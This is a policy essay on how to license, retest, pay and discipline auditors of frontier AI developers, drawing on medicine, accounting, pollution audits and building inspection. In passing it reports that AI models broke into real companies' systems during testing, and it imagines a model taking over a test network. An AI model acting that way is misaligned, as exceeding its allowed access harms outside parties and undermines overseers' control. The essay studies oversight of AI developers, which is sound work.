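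Meetings raised the share of doctors who followed the advice by about 7 percentage points on average compared with no training, for example from 50% to 57%. The median effect was only 4 points, and the results varied widely. Patients' health outcomes improved by about 3 points on average, with a median of just 0.1. The reviewers had moderate confidence in these findings, but very little in any comparison between lectures and interactive sessions.

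So training works a little, but the doctors in these trials were taught specific changes that had been chosen for them. An hours rule lets people choose their own courses, so its effect is probably smaller. Cochrane also found signs that meetings changed simple behaviour more than complex behaviour. A short course could probably get more AI auditors to check that a test machine is offline, but it would do less to improve their judgment about whether a risk report overstates its evidence.

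The best study of repeat certification uses a rule change for American internists, who specialize in adult medicine. Their certificates once lasted for life, but those issued from 1990 lasted only ten years. In *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014), Bradley Gray and colleagues compared 956 internists who certified in 1991 and had to recertify with 974 who certified in 1989 and did not have to, according to MDedge. The two groups had almost the same amount of experience, which makes this a fairly good comparison.

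Gray and colleagues compared the patients of doctors who had to recertify with the patients of doctors who did not. Both groups had similar rates of hospital admissions that good outpatient care should prevent, and care cost slightly less when the doctor had to recertify. Gray worked for the board that runs the scheme, which presumably wanted to see a benefit for patients, so the lack of one is more believable. But Gray and colleagues say in *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014) that the results neither support nor rule out an effect on quality. Another comparison, at four medical centres for military veterans, found no significant difference on ten measures of primary care.

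*Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* compared 1,260 internists who first certified in 1991 by whether they still held their certificates 20 years later. Those who did performed somewhat better on several measures of care, but this may be because conscientious doctors are more likely to recertify. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the earlier research and did not find strong evidence that recertified doctors' patients do better.

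A regulator with only this evidence would struggle to justify retesting anybody. The case for retesting AI auditors depends on their knowledge going out of date much faster than a doctor's.

### How quickly AI evaluation changes

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI wrote to test AI models. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that such access can invalidate a test even if the developer never trains a model on the questions. An auditor who qualified in 2024 might not have thought to ask who had seen the questions.

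In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks for estimating how long a job AI models can complete, and to different testing software. An auditor comparing an old score with a new one would have needed to know about both changes.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of its automated tests of AI research ability that the tests could no longer help rule out the next level of danger. The company relied partly on a survey of its own staff instead, so an auditor who had studied the automated tests the year before would have had to judge a questionnaire. METR later criticized the survey for its small sample and a missing answer, and those criticisms required only statistics that have been in textbooks for decades.

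About half of the first syllabus can change. If a share r of that half goes out of date each year, and every topic in it is equally likely to be affected, then after t years a share 1 − (1 − r)^t of what an auditor learned from it would be out of date.

With a quarter of the changeable material going out of date each year, about 58% (1 − 0.75³) is out of date after three years. Since this material makes up roughly half of the syllabus, the auditor is out of date on about 13% of the whole syllabus after one year and 29% after three.

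| Goes out of date each year | Stale after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| 25% | 25% | 44% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% |

Nobody has measured the true rate, so 25% is only an illustration. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought the shift to AI agents had changed about 80% of the methods, which suggests that the rate can be much higher in some years. The formula also leaves out new topics, which an auditor may never have learned. Even at 10% a year, an auditor on a doctor's ten-year testing cycle would be out of date on about 65% of the changeable material by her next test.

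### Fixed dates and sudden changes

A yearly test would catch most of this, but important changes can come at any point between tests. If they come at random times, an auditor who is tested yearly will learn of each one from her next test after six months on average, or after a year if she is tested every two years. A regulator could make the delay much shorter by sending out a notice within a week of each change and a short test within two months.

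The incidents of 2026 show why the notice should come first. In July, Anthropic explained why its models had broken into real companies' systems, but by September that explanation had proved wrong. A regulator that set a test in August could safely have asked auditors how they would confirm that a test machine was offline, but if it had asked why the models attacked, it would have marked the wrong answer as correct.

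A compulsory test after every incident would also become a nuisance. Evaluators disclosed at least half a dozen mistakes in the second half of 2026, and auditors tested on each one would soon stop reading carefully. A regulator could send notices about every mistake and set a test only when auditors need to do something differently. For example, the router error in AISI's simulated network might deserve a notice, while the open internet connections would justify a test.

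The SRA's proposed power to order training in a particular subject would allow this sort of response. Reactor operators' training combines the two approaches. Operators take tests on fixed dates and must keep up with changes to the plant in between. A sensible version for AI auditors would be a short yearly test on what has changed, one or two extra tests when something urgent comes up, and a new practical file to review every two or three years. The yearly test should leave out statistics and audit principles, which auditors have already been tested on and use at work.

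These tests need supervision. Since 2022, American internists have been able to answer about 30 questions a quarter at home instead of sitting one long examination. That is much more convenient, but an AI auditor tested this way could have a model answer the questions. A short video interview with an examiner would make cheating harder and show whether the auditor can explain her answers.

### Who keeps the syllabus current

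A yearly test is useful only if somebody keeps it up to date. Manheim and colleagues want a permanent AI Audit Standards Board, partly because they think standards written today are unlikely to be good enough in a year. They point out that ChatGPT went through several underlying models and gained image tools in less than a year. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, for example when its users get better software for designing proteins.

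Developers, regulators and members of the public would all take part in the board's work, but developers would not control it. The board would keep revising its standards. Manheim and colleagues note that no body currently has the authority to decide that a standard is obsolete, so auditors can't tell which of several conflicting documents to follow.

The proposal sensibly separates the people who set the rules from the companies under audit. But a board with so many interests to consult may be slow. Manheim and colleagues cite financial accounting as a model, yet America's accounting standards board took from 2006 to 2016 to finish its current rules on leases. The SRA has not been quick either. Its plan to add AI to the solicitors' competence statement, which Legal Futures reported in October 2026, came nearly four years after ChatGPT's release.

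They also want the board to give auditors flexibility instead of a fixed procedure. That is probably right for a changing field, but it makes the examiner's job harder, because fewer questions have a single correct answer as the board leaves more to auditors' judgment.

The June 2026 version of California's SB 813, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, would have required a commission to review its standards at least once a year and revise them for changes in law, technology and good practice. The commission would also have had to publish the date each standard was last revised, which is an easy way to show auditors what might be out of date. Only one of the seven seats was for an academic expert in AI safety, so the commission would have depended heavily on its working groups. The enacted law dropped the commission, but the state agency that replaced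 it could still choose to review its criteria every year.

A yearly review is about right for the board's standards but too slow for urgent updates. A regulator could give urgent updates to a small panel of working evaluators, who could issue notices without waiting for the board. Each fast-changing topic in the syllabus could also expire after a year unless the panel renewed it, and examiners would have to stop testing expired topics. This would make removal the default, because committees find it much easier to add topics than to remove them.

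### Whether retesting drives out the best people

Good evaluators have plenty of other work, and if they need a licence only to sign audits, they can easily stop signing and carry on testing models. If each new licensing test pushes a few of them to do that, the remaining signatories may know the latest methods but be worse at the job.

Doctors' experience gives this objection some support. *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, a critical article, cites an estimate that recertification costs a general internist about $23,600 over ten years, most of it the value of the doctor's time. Nearly 23,000 doctors signed a petition against the board's changes to the scheme, which by 2014 included yearly fees and more frequent assessments. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* presents the opposing argument that patients deserve some assurance that their doctors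 have kept up.

Signing a petition takes little effort, and the signatures don't show that good doctors gave up medicine. Recertification rates are more telling. Buscemi and colleagues found that few internists with lifetime certificates chose to recertify, and that even leaders of the profession did so at relatively low rates. Most experienced people skip the test when they can. A regulator therefore can't make retesting voluntary and expect the best auditors to take it, but it also can't assume that they will accept any requirement.

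The regulator can keep the burden on auditors low. One 90-minute test and two half-hour updates would take two and a half hours a year, plus preparation, and a good auditor should be doing much of the reading anyway. Firms could pay the fees. The regulator could also excuse experts from the yearly test if they help write or try out questions, which would improve the test and give those experts a reason to stay.

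The penalty for failing matters more than the number of hours. Suppose a competent auditor takes three tests a year and has a 95% chance of passing each one. Over five years, she has a 54% chance of failing at least one of the 15 tests, so a rule that suspended auditors after one failure would suspend more than half of the competent ones in that time. If she can retake each test once, with the same 95% chance of passing, her chance of failing any test twice falls to about 4%. She should be able to keep signing between the two attempts, with a second licensed auditor checking her work on the subject she failed.

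## Independence, discipline and liability

A client worth millions of dollars to an audit firm can lead even a lead auditor who has passed every knowledge test to sign a report she doubts. Ethics exams offer little protection. In 2022 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid a $100 million penalty, in part because dozens of its American auditors had cheated on the ethics exams required for their licences.

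### What stands behind a lawyer's licence

Solicitors in England and Wales must act honestly, with integrity and in the best interests of each client. If those duties conflict, the ones that protect the wider public come first. A client who gets poor service can complain to the firm and then to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order compensation. The Solicitors Regulation Authority handles misconduct, imposing modest fines itself and prosecuting serious cases before the independent Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal. The tribunal can fine solicitors any amount, suspend them or strike them off, which ends their right to practise. Since a 1993 judgment, the courts have expected it to strike off nearly every solicitor who has been dishonest, however good their work.

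Firms must also carry insurance of at least £2 million per claim, or £3 million for most companies and limited partnerships. If a solicitor steals a client's money and no insurance covers the loss, the client can apply to a compensation fund that the whole profession pays for.

Discipline and liability for lawyers depend mostly on clients noticing that something went wrong. Clients usually have good reason to complain, because they pay the lawyer to take their side. The opponent can hire another lawyer, and a judge decides between them. An AI developer pays an auditor to inform other people, sometimes about things the developer would rather keep quiet. The US Supreme Court drew the same distinction for accountants in 1984, when it refused to give their working papers the protection that lawyers' working papers have. It described the lawyer as a confidential adviser and advocate, and the auditor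 as a public watchdog.

A regulator that copied the solicitors' code for AI auditors would therefore get the rules on loyalty and confidentiality wrong. Auditors should owe their first loyalty to the report's readers, and they need more freedom than lawyers to disclose what they learn. Developers won't complain about lenient audits, so the regulator would have to look for them itself.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

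The Indian state of Gujarat has long had a system much like the one Illinois is about to start. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what would happen if factories no longer hired and paid their auditors.

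These auditors already had credentials. Each four-person team had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience in environmental management. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

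The audits were nevertheless largely worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

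The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

| | Existing system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Unannounced repeat measurements of 20% of readings |
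| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements, or "back-checks". The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new rules, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

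Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it reported more truthfully under the new rules, which changed who hired it and whether anyone would check its work. Each firm's credentials were the same under both systems, so this is strong evidence that credentials alone were not enough. It doesn't show that they were useless, because an auditor still needs to know how to take a water sample.

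The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. They argue that each rule depends on the others. A plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would be less effective if lenient auditors kept winning more business. The regulator later adopted part of the package. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator's 2015 guidelines require random assignment, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors now receive a predetermined fee.

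Back-checks would be harder in AI. In Gujarat, a technician could return to the same chimney about ten days later with the same equipment. A second team of AI evaluators could rerun a test if the developer had kept the exact model version and all the settings, but a rerun couldn't check an opinion about acceptable risk. Paying auditors more for agreeing with a second opinion would also be unwise, since they might learn to guess what the second team would say.

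There would also be few audits to sample. If six developers need an audit each year, checking 20% of audits means checking about one. Checking 20% of the findings in every audit would be better. An auditor who falsified five findings would then have a 67% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8⁵), and one who falsified ten, an 89% chance. But if an auditor falsified only the most important finding, it would go unchecked four times out of five, so the regulator should always check the most important findings and choose the rest at random.

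### What accountants learned from Enron

American accountants had a demanding examination and a code of ethics long before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen had the expertise to see the problem. Carl Bass, an accountant in the group that advised its auditors on difficult questions, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. But Andersen didn't want to lose Enron as a client, and it took Bass off the Enron work after Enron complained about him.

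Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. Congress also required a committee of each listed company's directors, instead of its managers, to choose the auditor. But the company still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress rejected compulsory rotation of auditors, which three former heads of the securities regulator had supported.

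The PCAOB's inspectors still often find that firms signed audit opinions without enough evidence to support them. This happened in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for the four largest firms was lower, falling from 26% to 20%. These figures don't measure how many company accounts are wrong, because inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits and an unsupported opinion can still be correct. But qualified accountants led these audits, and a licence for AI auditors is meant to prevent this same failure.

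The inspections seem to help. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them with auditors in countries that didn't. Those open to inspection were more willing to report that a client might fail or had weak internal controls. Firms also take inspections seriously enough to cheat. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, which allowed it to revise its files in advance. An AI regulator should keep its choice of audits secret and restrict its inspectors from moving straight to the firms they inspect.

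In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the securities regulator, but the Senate did not pass the provision. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) still cites the PCAOB's oversight of auditors as a precedent for AI. The precedent is useful, but after more than twenty years of inspections, accountants still often sign audit reports too early.

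### California's rules on independence and removal

California's AB 1405 goes further than the Illinois Act in regulating auditors' conduct. Under the enacted text on CalMatters, registered auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee from the audited company doesn't count as such a relationship. Auditors also may not check systems they helped build, or assign to an audit anyone who worked for the company in the past 12 months in a role with material responsibility for what the audit covers.

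Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill also banned them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped this ban. An auditor could now finish a favourable report, apply to the developer and start work there within days. There was a reason to drop the ban, since developers are among the main employers of people with these skills and some experts would refuse to audit if it closed off those jobs for a year. But auditors who hope to work for a developer will be reluctant to annoy it. A ban of six months or a year that applied only to the lead auditor would deter few people from working in the field.

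Anyone may report a registered auditor for misconduct, and auditing firms may not stop their staff from doing so or punish them for it. The Government Operations Agency decides whether to investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal.

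It makes sense to give an auditor who left a section out of a report a chance to fix it, but an auditor who knowingly signed a false report can't undo that. AB 1405 also doesn't give the agency an express power to fine or suspend auditors, so the agency may hesitate to punish moderate misconduct. A solicitors' tribunal has many more options. Nothing in AB 1405 expressly stops the people who ran a removed firm from registering a new one, a gap that a personal licence would close.

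The state is better prepared to discipline independent verification organisations. The text of SB 813 on GovBuddy requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending their designation, taking into account false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

Illinois has no comparable process. Its civil penalties apply to developers, and the General Assembly gave no official the power to discipline auditors. In both California and Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still switch auditors the following year. If an annual audit costs $2 million and a satisfied client usually stays for five years, an auditor that issues a critical report in the first year could lose $8 million in future fees without the developer breaking the rule.

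### Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Anthropic calls the search for a lenient assessor "evaluator shopping". Besides ratings and random assignment, it suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, making them certify their independence, and possibly restricting which jobs they can take afterwards. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could publish anything else, including concerns about how the developer treated them.

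These measures would remove much of the incentive to be lenient. The weakest is Anthropic's suggestion to rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, because a rater who can't see the confidential evidence may reward a well-written report over an accurate one. Random assignment has the best evidence from Gujarat, but Anthropic says only that agencies "could" use it, particularly in high-stakes cases.

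The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to audits. This comes close to the Gujarat package, and it would help new auditing firms, which would no longer need to win a developer's trust to get work. But the industry fees would be opt-in, so a developer that expected a harsh audit could stay out unless the law made participation a condition of meeting its audit duty.

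A single clearinghouse would also have great power over a small profession. If its leaders were too close to the developers, or to a government that favoured one of them, every audit could suffer. The Federation of American Scientists worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so it wants private auditors to do the work. But those auditors would still depend on the clearinghouse for assignments. Publishing the rules and results of the draw would make favouritism easier to spot.

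The draw can't be fully random, because a cybersecurity expert shouldn't lead an audit that is mostly about biology. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise, funded by a mix of public money and industry fees. In a pool of eight firms, perhaps four would have the right skills and one of those would have a conflict of interest, leaving three to draw from, which is enough to stop a developer from choosing its own auditor. Each appointment could last three years, because a new auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems.

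The government could also do the most sensitive audits itself. No developer would pay the auditor, but the government would have to match AI companies' salaries, and its auditors could face political instead of commercial pressure.

### The case for mandatory insurance

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil (2026) proposes replacing the licensed verifier with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and insurers would assess each developer's safety before setting a premium, using their own experts or a hired evaluator. Insurers would lose money on claims if they were too lenient and lose customers to competitors if they were too strict.

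Weil's best example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who would have to pay if a building burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works because people who buy a toaster bear the risk of electrocution themselves. Customers put much less pressure on frontier AI developers, because most of the people at risk are not customers.

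The government's job would also be easier, because it would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, rather than judge which models are safe. Insurers have covered other new risks, including satellites and nuclear reactors, without a record of past losses.

The idea has a history in accounting, where Ronen's *Post-Enron Reform* proposed that companies buy insurance to compensate investors for misleading accounts, instead of appointing and paying their own auditors. The proposal has never become standard practice.

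Insurance works badly for the largest disasters, as Weil admits. Those disasters are the reason for frontier AI audits. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer's policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million, so it has little reason to spend money on reducing the risk.

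Weil replies that precautions such as better security and containment reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. That is partly true. A developer that secures its test machines will suffer fewer small hacking incidents and probably fewer large ones, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen might cause no insured losses until it causes an enormous one. For extreme risks, Weil wants insurers to publish their assessments and be liable for false ones, with some direct public oversight. This would bring back much of the system of expert opinions that insurance was supposed to replace.

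Weil also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar argument and cites lawyers as a precedent. Many of the largest American law firms compete for clients but insure one another through insurers they jointly own. Firms that pay for each other's mistakes have a reason to monitor each other. A handful of AI developers might do this well because they understand the technology, but they would also share an interest in keeping embarrassing findings quiet.

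Insurers may not even be good at assessing ordinary risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security. But the paper is mainly about businesses that use AI, and an insurer could demand far more information from a frontier developer in return for a large policy, especially if the law made the policy compulsory.

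In a post on LawAI's blog, someone who works for an AI insurance start-up asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or just help their customers avoid liability. Until that is known, insurance looks more useful as an addition to independent audits than as a replacement. An insurer with billions of dollars at stake would read an audit report critically.

### Whether auditors should be personally liable

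Neither Illinois nor California has given victims a specific right to sue an AI auditor. Illinois rules out private lawsuits under its Act, although people may still be able to sue under other laws. A lead auditor who signs a false report there may therefore risk little beyond her reputation.

Unlimited personal liability would be a poor solution. Suppose a court orders an AI auditor with $1 million in savings to pay $1 billion. She can't pay more than she owns, so the other $999 million gives her almost no extra reason to be careful. The threat of it could still scare her out of the job, and the people most willing to replace her would be those with the least to lose. Nobody knows how many auditors this would deter, but the field is so small that losing even a few would hurt it.

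An auditor may also be sued over an honest mistake. If the chance is one in 200 each year, she has about a 10% chance of being sued at least once in a 20-year career. An auditor worried about this might fill her report with warnings and refuse to state any useful conclusion.

Countries have limited this problem for accountants. German law, for example, caps what an auditor of a listed company must pay for ordinary negligence at €16 million, but sets no cap for deliberate wrongdoing. In the United States, the PCAOB made firms name the partner in charge of each audit in a separate filing, partly because accountants feared that naming partners in the audit report would expose them to more lawsuits.

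AI auditors could have similar rules. Someone who knowingly signs a false statement, or signs without looking at the evidence, should lose her licence and be personally liable. For honest errors, the firm should pay up to a fixed limit and carry insurance. The firm can spread that cost over many audits, and its insurer would have a reason to ask how it supervises its staff. Limiting liability would also reduce the risk of losing firms. Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies, and AI auditing will start with fewer firms.

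### Refusing to sign

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to add safeguards to any model that takes over a test network in at least two of 12 attempts. The developer reports no successes in nine attempts, describes the other three as void, and does not add the safeguards. The lead auditor asks for the records of the three void attempts, since two successes among them would mean the developer had broken its promise. The developer refuses, citing security.

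She should first put the request in writing and explain why those records matter. The Illinois Act gives her a right to see them, and she can answer the security objection by offering to read them on the company's premises without taking notes. If the company still refuses, she can ask to rerun the three attempts on the same version of the model. Three new failures would be reassuring but wouldn't show what happened the first time. She should also take the matter to the senior executive responsible for the framework, who may not know that a manager is blocking the audit.

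If none of this works, she has to decide how far the gap affects her conclusion. Under international standards, financial auditors who can't get important evidence give a "qualified" opinion if the problem is confined to one part of the accounts. If it could affect the accounts as a whole, they decline to give an opinion or, where the law allows, withdraw from the audit. Here, she needs the missing records to determine whether the company needed extra safeguards, which are central to the framework. She should report what she could confirm about the other duties and state that she can't tell whether the company substantially complied.

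She should then sign that report. The public would learn more from it than from her walking out, even if walking out might feel more principled. The developer has to publish her report, and would struggle to justify redacting the fact that she reached no conclusion. She refuses only to sign a statement that the company complied. If the missing records later show three ordinary software crashes, her report will still be accurate, because she never accused the company of breaking its promise.

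A senior partner at her own firm could then replace her with a colleague willing to accept the company's explanation, much as Andersen moved Bass. The regulator should require the firm to keep her written objection in the file and to explain to the regulator why it changed the lead auditor.

The developer could also dismiss the whole firm before it delivers the report and hire another, and the Illinois Act doesn't require anyone to disclose this. The Act protects certain developers' employees who report dangers to the state, but an outside auditor probably isn't covered, and the company may have made her sign a confidentiality agreement. The Attorney General could argue that an audit done without the necessary records doesn't satisfy the Act, but only if someone tells the office that the records are missing.

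American financial regulation has a remedy for this. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements, and the old auditor must state in a letter whether the company's account is correct. The new auditor must ask the old one about disagreements before accepting the job. Illinois could adopt the same rules and let auditors report withheld evidence to the state in confidence. Anthropic would go further and let a government agency seek fines, or a ban on releasing new models, if an evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.

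An auditor who refused to certify compliance might still struggle to find her next client, because developers talk to each other. If a central fund paid her and a random draw decided where she worked next, she could refuse and still be auditing another developer the following year.

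## Starting the scheme: numbers, timetable and transition

A random draw protects an auditor who refuses to sign, but only if there are enough auditors to draw from. Nobody yet knows how many auditors Illinois will need in 2028, or how many people could do the job.

### How many auditors

The answer depends on how many developers the law covers, how often each needs an audit, how many people have to sign, and how many of them have a conflict of interest. Every figure in this table is an assumption except the single yearly audit, which Illinois requires.

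| | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 6 | 15 | Low: the best-known American developers. High: more cloud companies, plus Chinese and European developers above both thresholds |
| Audits per developer each year | 1 | 3 | Illinois requires one; the June 2026 federal draft would add two |
| Licensed signatories per audit | 1 | 3 | The lead auditor alone, or with specialists in biology and cybersecurity |
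| Audits one person can sign each year | 3 | 2 | A guess that each takes four to six months |
| Signatories unavailable, mostly through conflicts | 25% | 50% | A guess; many evaluators have worked for developers |
| **People needed** | **3** | **135** | |

In the high case, 45 audits need 135 signatures. That is enough work for about 68 people, or twice as many if half of them are unavailable at any time. In the low case, two people could do all the work, with a third person as cover.

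Three people would be too few for a draw, though. It could take a pool of eight firms to leave each developer with three firms that have the right skills and no conflict of interest. Each firm needs at least one lead auditor, so the realistic minimum is eight people. If only lead auditors need a licence, the high case falls from 135 people to 45.

A range of 8 to 45 is still wide, but Illinois will soon be able to narrow it. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the state will publish a list of those that file, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A regulator could then count the developers on that list instead of guessing how many there are.

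### What small numbers do to an examination

Suppose half of all candidates pass and 15% of licence holders leave the work each year. Licensing eight lead auditors would take 16 candidates at the start, then only two or three a year to replace those who leave. Licensing 45 would take 90 candidates at first, then about 14 a year. Even if specialists need licences too, the high case would eventually need about 40 candidates a year.

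The fewer the candidates, the more the examination costs per person. If, for illustration, writing and running it costs $1.5 million a year and marking costs $3,000 per candidate, the total is $18,000 per person with 100 candidates and about $97,000 with 16. Evaluators are unlikely to pay anything close to $97,000, but developers could cover the cost. If six developers split the $1.5 million, each would pay $250,000, or 0.05% of the $500 million in revenue at which the Illinois audit rule begins to apply. Illinois already makes large developers pay their share of the state agency's administrative costs.

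Registers have the same problem. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate by the state's Government Operations Agency that an earlier version of California's auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Split among 100 auditors, that would be at least $50,000 each, while among 2,000 it could be as little as $2,500. California's register covers many kinds of AI audit, so it may attract enough people to keep the fee affordable, but a register for frontier auditors alone would not.

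With so few candidates, the pass mark is also hard to set consistently. If each of 16 candidates has an even chance of passing, anywhere from 4 to 12 of them could pass through luck alone. A regulator that saw a 25% pass rate one year and a 75% pass rate the next couldn't tell whether the exam had become easier. It would have to rely on its experts' estimates of the exam's difficulty and on repeating some questions from year to year, which is risky when most candidates know each other and could share the questions.

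The examiners will know the candidates too. A scheme might need eight people to write the questions, set the pass mark, mark the files and play the developer's head of testing. That is as many people as would be needed as lead auditors in the low case. Some would be examining friends, former colleagues or employees of a rival firm. Removing names from written work helps a little, but an examiner may recognise a colleague's style, and an interview can't be anonymous. Examiners from abroad or from financial auditing could sit alongside the AI evaluators, and a second marker could grade the interview from a transcript.

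Developers also want to hire the people qualified to be auditors. A developer that recruited two of eight lead auditors would shrink the pool by a quarter for itself and its competitors. Paying auditors well from a central fund would help retain them, but replacements take time to train. England's trainee building inspectors work on two-year contracts. On that schedule, an AI auditor who started training in mid-2027 would be ready in mid-2029, well after the first Illinois audits.

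The best remedy for the small number of candidates is probably to have other AI auditors take the same general knowledge paper. The UK government estimates that the British AI assurance industry alone employs about 12,500 people. If 2% of them took the paper each year, it would have 250 candidates, and only the practical examination for frontier auditors would still have very few.

### The examination few software engineers took

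American engineers have already tried a licensing examination for a young computing profession. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and at first let experienced people qualify without an examination. Computing organisations disagreed about whether the field was ready. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computing society, opposed licensing in 1999. It thought licensing was premature and would do little to improve software, partly because nobody knew what engineers needed to know to make software reliable. Supporters, including the computer scientist David Parnas, replied that there was already a core of knowledge that everyone writing safety-critical software should have.

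Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006. From then until a software examination arrived in 2013, applicants had to pass an examination in another branch of engineering, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) by NSPE, the professional engineers' society. NSPE, Texas's licensing board and two other engineering bodies began campaigning for the software examination in 2007. Ten state boards had to support the idea in writing, and a study of software engineers' work followed. After approving the project, the examiners expected to need another two and a half to three years, according to C+S Engineer Media's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*.

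The examination drew 81 candidates in its first five sittings, about 16 each time, according to NCEES, the national council that writes engineers' licensing examinations. NCEES rules require a review when an examination has fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row. Only 19 people registered for April 2018, and NCEES ended the examination after the April 2019 sitting.

Tim Miller, who ran the examinations, gave NSPE two reasons. Few software engineering graduates were taking the general engineering examination, so they were unlikely to go on to the specialist one that follows it. Also, most state boards were not regulating software engineering, so people had little reason to take either examination.

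The withdrawal therefore doesn't show that the Association for Computing Machinery was right. Almost nobody had to take the examination, so we can't tell from it whether a compulsory one would have improved software or wasted time. Small numbers alone didn't make NCEES drop an examination either. It kept the one in agricultural and biological engineering, which had only 37 first-time candidates in April 2017, compared with 15 for software.

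AI auditors are in a better position in one respect, because Illinois requires large developers to buy an audit. But it doesn't require the lead auditor to pass an examination, so a voluntary one could also draw too few candidates. Under NCEES's rule, an examination for frontier auditors would face a review after its first few sittings in both the low and the high case. A regulator should plan for that review, and for low turnout, from the start. It should also not require evaluators to pass an older profession's examination first.

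### Building inspectors after Grenfell

England had the opposite problem, because thousands of building inspectors had to qualify quickly. A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, which required inspectors to register and prove their competence. Working unregistered after April 2024 is a criminal offence, according to the UK government's *Registered building inspectors*.

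The Building Safety Regulator published its competence standard in April 2023, only a year before the deadline of 6 April 2024. Construction Enquirer's *Building control system on verge of collapse* (2024) reported that at least 4,500 qualified inspectors were needed. By February 2024, LABC, which represents council inspectors, was warning that inspections would stop and had asked for six more months.

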